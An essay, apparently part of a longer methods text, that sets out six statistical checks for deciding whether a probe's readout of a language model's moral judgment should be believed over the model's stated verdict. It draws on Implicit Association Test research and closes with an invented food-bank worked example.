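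Measuring accuracy also requires a right answer. Researchers can agree on labels for clear cases, which are also the cases where models' stated verdicts hardly change. Contested dilemmas, where a readout would be most useful, may have no agreed label. Researchers can still test a readout's reliability on these dilemmas by repeating the measurement, because that doesn't require knowing the right answer.

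A probe's high accuracy may not come from the property it is named after. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) trained probes on hidden states to recognise which kind of test a question came from. A comparison probe based on the prompt did nearly as well, so the hidden states seemed to add little information beyond the text.

The materials for a better study already exist. Liga and colleagues have published their 227 pairs, and a researcher could train several probes and apply them to every phrase with and without "morally". The pairs are mostly clear cases, so the resulting coefficient would probably overstate the probes' reliability. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten dilemmas would be a harder test. Two of their four models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, have open weights, so a researcher could test whether the probe's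 readout or the model's stated verdict changes more across the same texts.

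## When to believe the probe over the stated answer

A researcher shouldn't believe a probe's readouts just because they change less than the model's verdicts when the cases are reworded. The readouts may be consistently measuring the wrong thing. When the readouts and verdicts disagree, a researcher can work through six checks, ordered roughly from least to most work. The first four need only readouts and answers on a shared set of cases, while the last two need new cases and new tasks. Researchers should keep relying on the stated answer until a readout has passed all six, mainly because of how the IAT has performed compared with self-report.

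### 1. Treat both measures alike

The readout and the stated answer should cover the same cases in the same wordings, and each should be averaged over the same number of measurements. Suppose a single readout has a reliability of .50 and a single stated answer .75. A researcher who averages four readouts per case but asks the model only once will compare .80 with .75 and conclude that the probe is more reliable, even though averaging four stated answers would have given .92.

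The stated answer should also be recorded as the probability of "wrong", averaged over wordings, rather than as a single printed word. If these probabilities are normally distributed around the cut-off, reducing each one to a verdict lowers their correlation with any other measure by about a fifth.

The comparison also depends on when each number is taken. Wu and Shi took the probe's reading and the model's own rating at the same point, calculating the rating as the average of the digits 1 to 6, weighted by the probability of each. This is harder with a model that reasons before answering, because a probe at the end of the prompt may pick up an early leaning that the reasoning later overturns. The gap then shows that the verdict changed during the reasoning, and the later verdict may well be the better one.

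A comparison fails this check if the probe's advantage disappears once the stated answer gets the same treatment.

### 2. Compare the disagreement with the error

To compare the two measures on one case, the researcher first puts both on a standard scale by subtracting the mean across cases and dividing by the standard deviation. If the errors are independent, a gap has to exceed

1.96 × √((1 − reliability of the readout) + (1 − reliability of the answer))

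standard deviations before it is clearly more than noise.

| Reliability of the readout | Reliability of the stated answer | Gap needed (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .75 | 1.7 |
| .80 | .75 | 1.3 |
| .85 | .90 | 1.0 |

Clinical researchers use the same kind of rule to decide whether a patient has changed. *suddengains*, an article on software that looks for abrupt improvements during therapy, traces it to Jacobson and Truax. Their version uses test-retest reliability, but some later studies use internal consistency instead. *Psychometric properties of the original and short versions*, a study of a falls questionnaire for people with Parkinson's disease, notes that researchers have not agreed on which to use, and reports both. Researchers using a probe face the same kind of choice, between its reliability after retraining alone and its reliability after retraining and rewording. If these are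 .80 and .50, as in the earlier example, using .80 sets the threshold at 1.3 when it should be 1.7.

Wu and Shi trained each probe on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. To estimate the error in the gap directly, they resampled the 70 events 10,000 times, refitted the probe and both ends of its scale each time, and computed an interval from the results. They fixed the layers and the decision rule in advance, so they could not pick the layer with the most striking gap. The interval covers error from the choice of training events, but it doesn't show how much either number would change if the question were reworded.

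A large set of cases will produce some large gaps between the probe and the stated answer by chance. With 200 cases, reliabilities of .50 and .75, and a correlation of .40 between the two measures, about 24 gaps will exceed 1.7 SD. If both measures reflected exactly the same judgment, about 11 would exceed it from noise alone. So the total suggests some real disagreement, but if a researcher publishes only the most dramatic example, that gap may be noise.

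Standard scores also remove any overall difference between the probe and the stated answer. A claim that the model "really" judges an act wrong therefore needs a comparison on the original scale too, using the stricter error that applies to fixed cut-offs.

### 3. Compute the reliability of the gap itself

A researcher who sorts cases by the gap between the probe's reading and the model's output is using that gap as a score. Professional standards for psychological testing require anyone who acts on a difference between scores to report how reliable that difference is. By the rule for difference scores, if two measures each have a reliability of .80 and correlate .60, the gap between them has a reliability of only .50.

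The more closely the two measures agree in the long run, the more reliable each has to be. For two measures with reliabilities of .80:

| Correlation without error | Observed correlation | Reliability of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| .50 | .40 | .67 |
| .75 | .60 | .50 |
| .90 | .72 | .29 |
| 1 | .80 | 0 |

If the probe and the stated answer would correlate at .90 without measurement error, both would need reliabilities of about .96 for the gap between them to have a reliability of .70. A probe that mostly agrees with the model's answers is therefore poor at identifying the cases where they differ, unless the researcher averages over many occasions. With single-occasion reliabilities of .50 and .75 and a correlation of .40, the gap's reliability is .38. Raising this to about .80 takes seven occasions, each with a new wording and a new probe.

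These figures assume that the readout and the answer have independent errors, which is doubtful when both come from the same prompt. A wording that makes an act sound worse may raise both numbers, and the shared part cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Suppose the two measures each have a reliability of .80 and their observed correlation is .60. If half of the error in each comes from the wording and affects both equally, the gap's reliability is .75 instead of .50. The researcher can avoid assuming anything about the errors by computing the gap separately on each occasion and correlating the gaps between occasions. If the cases with the largest gaps are different each time, there is no stable disagreement to explain.

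### 4. Correct the correlation for error

A low correlation between readouts and stated answers can look like evidence of two separate judgments. Charles Spearman's correction, from 1904, estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Two measures with reliabilities of .50 and .75 would correlate only .61 on average, even if they measured the same judgment. Corrected for this unreliability, an observed correlation of .40 becomes .40 / .61 = .65, so the two measures disagree less than they seem to.

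The best-known figure for humans comes from *A meta-analysis on the correlation between the Implicit Association Test...* (Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues, 2005), which found an average correlation of .24 between implicit and explicit measures across 126 studies. *What moderates implicit–explicit consistency?* (Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues, 2005) explains that this average is already corrected for measurement error, so it would be a mistake to apply Spearman's formula to it. The same review describes a study of attitudes on 57 topics in which the median correlation was .37, rising to .48 in a reanalysis that removed measurement error. The raw correlations ranged from −.05 for attitudes to men and women to .70 for attitudes to abortion.

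Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues list five possible reasons for a low correlation between the IAT and self-reports. People may deliberately adjust their self-reports, lack access to their own associations, or retrieve different information from memory for each measure. The two methods may also differ in ways unrelated to attitudes, or the attitudes themselves may be independent. Only the last reason would mean that people hold two separate attitudes. The correlations were higher when self-reports were more spontaneous and when the two measures matched more closely in content. For example, the IAT agreed better with simple ratings than with complex questionnaires.

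A probe also needs to measure the same kind of judgment as the stated answer. If researchers train the probe on single acts labelled "wrong" or "acceptable", then ask the model which of two people in a quarrel is at fault, the correlation between the probe's output and the stated answer will be low whatever the model's judgments are.

Correcting a correlation for measurement error can overcorrect it. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated tasks in which people have to suppress a habitual response. The true correlation was .80, but the corrected estimates ran from .38 to 1.72, and a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The settings were realistic, since in 24 real tasks the noise in single trials was about eight times as large as the differences between people.

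The reliabilities are also estimates. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the usual confidence interval doesn't account for this and can be much too narrow. If all three figures come from 100 cases, Moss's more general formula gives the corrected correlation of .65 an interval from about .36 to .94. With an interval that wide, it's hard to tell whether the model has one judgment or two.

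Spearman's formula also over-corrects when the two measures share errors. In the example with a common wording effect, .10 of the observed .60 correlation came from shared error. The formula gives .60 / .80 = .75, but the right figure is .50 / .80, or about .63. Correlating readouts from one wording with answers from another avoids this shared wording error.

If a sound correction brings the correlation between the probe and the stated answer close to 1, both are noisy measures of the same thing, and the case for a hidden judgment fails. Critics of the IAT make a similar argument about people. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) argues that, after allowing for measurement error and method effects, a model with one attitude often fits the data as well as a model with separate implicit and explicit attitudes.

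### 5. Rule out a reliable readout of the wrong thing

A corrected correlation well below 1 shows that the probe and the stated answer differ in some way, but the difference need not be in moral judgment. Three other explanations are likely enough to test every time.

Liga and colleagues found features that responded mostly to the word "morally", so a researcher should remove such phrases and check whether the readouts keep their order. They also use a method that can show whether a model uses the information a probe finds. It applies the average effect of all the later layers to the hidden state at some layer to estimate the model's next word. They use it to test whether the hidden state contains the norm at stake when the prompt asks only for a good-or-bad judgment, and whether that information affects the judgment. If it doesn't, a readout of the norm should not be treated as a second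 verdict.

A second probe, trained on labels from a different group of people, should show the same gap between the probe's reading and the model's stated answer on the same case. If the gap shrinks or reverses, it reflects a disagreement between the model and the people who labelled the first probe's training data.

A model learns from text that records what people condemn, so its hidden states may contain the common opinion of an act as well as any judgment of its own. Psychologists have had a similar dispute about the IAT. Some suspect that the race IAT picks up a person's knowledge that their culture devalues Black people. Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues report that changing the labels "positive" and "negative" to "I like" and "I don't like" brought IAT scores closer to self-report, which supports the suspicion. But in seven large studies covering more than 50 topics, measures of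 cultural knowledge did not help predict IAT scores once self-reported attitudes were accounted for. Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues consider the question open.

Whether a measure picks up common opinion is easier to test in a model than in a person. The researcher can ask the model what most people would say about each case, then look at the cases where that answer differs from the model's own verdict. If the probe's readouts match common opinion in those cases, the probe measures common opinion.

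Lin's 2027 review cites a stricter requirement from validity theory, that the attribute must exist in the system and changes in it must cause changes in the score. A practical way to test this is to change a fact that should matter morally, such as whether the owner gave permission. The score of a probe that reads moral judgment should then change. If it doesn't, the probe is probably responding to the topic.

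### 6. Require the readout to predict new conduct

Adding the readout to the stated answer should improve predictions of what the model does in tasks that weren't used to train the probe. Suitable tasks include advising a user, or deciding whether to carry out a doubtful instruction when working as an agent.

A main argument for the IAT has always been that it should sometimes be believed over self-report, and the evidence is mixed. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Greenwald, Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji found that IAT scores correlated .274 on average with behaviour and similar outcomes, compared with .361 for self-report. The exception was socially sensitive topics, where self-report predicted less well but the IAT predicted about as well as it did elsewhere. This exception is the best argument for probes from human research, because developers train models to give moral verdicts carefully.

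However, Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues found that self-report predicted behaviour no worse on sensitive topics in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, a larger study of behaviour towards social groups that combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 participants. They suggest several reasons, including that nearly all their topics were sensitive, which left little to compare. People may also have managed their behaviour as carefully as their answers, which would keep the two in line. Similarly, if training has shaped both a language model's stated verdict and its conduct in a test, the verdict will predict the conduct well in that test but may fail elsewhere. The tasks should therefore include some in which the moral question is incidental.

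Standard IATs correlated only about .10 with behaviour in the analysis by Kurdi and colleagues. In a model that included both measures and corrected for measurement error, the IAT had a coefficient of .14 and self-report .11, so each seemed to help predict behaviour beyond what the other did. But only 20% of the implicit measures and 33% of the explicit ones had a reported reliability, so the researchers filled in the rest from a statistical distribution. The .14 is also an estimate for an IAT without measurement error, so a real score would add less. Half of the studies had 40 participants or fewer, too few to detect a correlation below .43 reliably.

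The correlation between IAT scores and behaviour averaged .37 in a small group of studies that used standard IATs, matched the test closely to the behaviour, and measured behaviour that compared two groups. It averaged .02 in studies without these features. These averages rest on 13 and 6 results, so they are mostly a reason to choose conduct that closely matches what the probe should measure.

Newer and larger studies find that self-report predicts behaviour better. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,108 studies, found that both kinds of attitude had small separate effects, and that the effect of explicit attitudes was larger. In *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes and discriminatory outcomes* (2026), Axt, Connor and colleagues report a study designed jointly by researchers with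 opposing views. It gave 2,114 White Americans four indirect measures, four self-report measures and four tasks that measure discrimination. Self-report explained about 45% of the variance in discrimination, and the indirect measures added about 2.5%. There was some sign that the indirect measures predicted discrimination better for people with less mental control or less motivation to control prejudice, as one would expect if the others were managing their responses.

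How often the IAT adds anything depends on what researchers predict. *Re-assessing the incremental predictive validity of Implicit Association Tests* covered 10 IATs and 250 outcomes. The IAT added to the prediction for 59% of the outcomes related to both it and self-report. The choice of indirect measure also matters. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* found that no two measures led to the same conclusion in more than 75% of analyses. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, call the added prediction negligible, and Schimmack finds no evidence that it is large enough to matter in practice.

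A second measure can improve prediction of behaviour without measuring a second attitude. In *On the predictive power of implicit measures*, Feraco (2025) simulated 1,000 people with a single attitude that influenced their behaviour, and two noisy measures of that attitude. The measures were linked to behaviour only through the attitude. Yet both had statistically significant coefficients (.19 and .10) when entered together in an ordinary regression, because each helped to correct the other's noise.

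Feraco then reanalysed the data from Axt and colleagues, adding a general attitude to the model, and the separate contribution of the indirect measures was no longer significant (.09). This reanalysis is less convincing than the simulation because the central part of the model, as printed, estimates eight quantities from six variances and covariances, so other sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well.

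The simulation suggests a better standard for probes, which is that the readout should improve the prediction of conduct more than asking the model again would. Suppose the stated answer and the readout both measure a single judgment, which correlates .40 with conduct. One stated answer with a reliability of .75 explains 12.0% of the variance in conduct. Adding a readout with a reliability of .50 raises this to 12.8%, but adding a second stated answer, in a new wording, raises it to 13.7%. A researcher who reports only the improvement from the readout could present it as evidence of a hidden judgment when there is none. The readout meets the standard if it still improves the prediction after the researcher has averaged enough stated answers to remove most of their error.

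### When a lower standard is enough

These checks are strict because they apply to claims about single cases. For comparisons between groups, *A standard for test reliability in group research* rejects even the conventional minimum reliability of .70 or .80, since extra participants can make up for a less reliable test. Similarly, an unreliable readout can show whether further training widened a model's average gap if it is used on many cases.

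But more cases can't remove an error that affects all of them, so the researcher has to use the same probe on both versions of the model and check that it still works on the later one.

Screening can also be useful when the measurements contain a lot of error. Suppose a team has time to examine only a tenth of its cases by hand and picks those with the largest gaps. With a gap reliability of .50, about 47% of the cases it picks will be among the tenth with the largest long-run gaps, compared with 10% if it picked at random. But the team will miss more than half of the cases it is looking for, so if screening finds no hidden disagreements, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

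### The stated answer as a commitment

Some would give the stated answer priority even over a readout that passes every check. A user can act on a stated answer, ask for the reasons behind it and point out that it contradicts an earlier one, but can do none of this with a readout, which is a weighted sum of the model's activations. Research on attitudes offers some support for this view. Hofmann, Gschwendner and colleagues distinguish associations, which become active whether or not a person accepts them, from propositions, which usually shape what people say only if they consider them true. For example, someone can feel disgust at a spider and still believe that it is harmless. If a readout measures something like the disgust, the stated answer is the better record of the model's judgment.

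Under Russell Fazio's MODE model, which the same review describes, the difference is smaller because both measures capture a single attitude. An indirect measure captures it immediately, and a self-report captures it after the person has had time to adjust the answer. People may adjust an answer to hide a prejudice or to correct one, and the size of the gap between the two measures doesn't show which they did.

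The weakness of this argument is that a commitment matters little if the model doesn't act on it. Jung and colleagues found that the values models endorsed in a questionnaire did not predict the advice they gave. If probe readouts predict a model's behavior better than its stated answers do, a user who relies on the answers will be wrong about what the model does, even if the model can defend those answers well. The sixth check is therefore the most important. In people, self-reports have usually predicted behavior better than the IAT has, so anyone proposing a new probe has to show that models are different.

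### A worked case

In an invented example with invented numbers, a volunteer at a food bank takes home two bags of groceries that a family had reserved but did not collect. The model gives "wrong" an average probability of .34 over five wordings. The average readout from four probes over the same wordings is .78. The case is one of a set of 100.

The treatment is equal, so the case passes the first check. Across the set, readouts have a mean of .50 and an SD of 0.20, and stated probabilities have a mean of .55 and an SD of 0.30. The volunteer's act is 1.4 SD above average by the readout and 0.7 SD below by the stated answer, a gap of 2.1 SD. With reliabilities of .85 and .90, the threshold is 1.0 SD, which the gap exceeds. It also exceeds the stricter threshold of about 1.7 SD that applies because the researcher noticed this case for having the largest gap of 100.

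The two measures correlate .55, so the gap between them has a reliability of .72. Moving the estimated gap towards the average, which is zero on standard scores, gives 1.5 SD (95% range 0.7 to 2.3). The corrected correlation between the measures is .63 (interval about .47 to .79). The probe has done well so far, because the disagreement is real, would appear again, and isn't just noise in two measures of the same thing.

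The researcher then changes the facts.

| Version of the case | Readout | Stated probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| original | .78 | .34 |
| staff let volunteers take uncollected food | .76 | .08 |
| the family has phoned to say it is on its way | .79 | .83 |

The stated answer changes as a moral judgment should, while the probe's readout hardly changes. The readout seems to reflect that someone took food meant for others, regardless of whether they were allowed to.

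For the last check, the model replies to a complaint about the person in each of the 100 cases, and raters score how harsh each reply is without seeing the stated answers or the probe's readouts. The stated answers explain 20% of the variance in harshness. Adding the readouts raises this to 20.5%, but adding stated answers from five new wordings instead raises it to 21%.

The researcher should believe the stated answer and report that the model probably does not judge the volunteer's act to be wrong. The conclusion would be different if the readout had fallen when the staff gave permission and risen when the family phoned, and if the replies had been harsh in the cases where only the readout was high.
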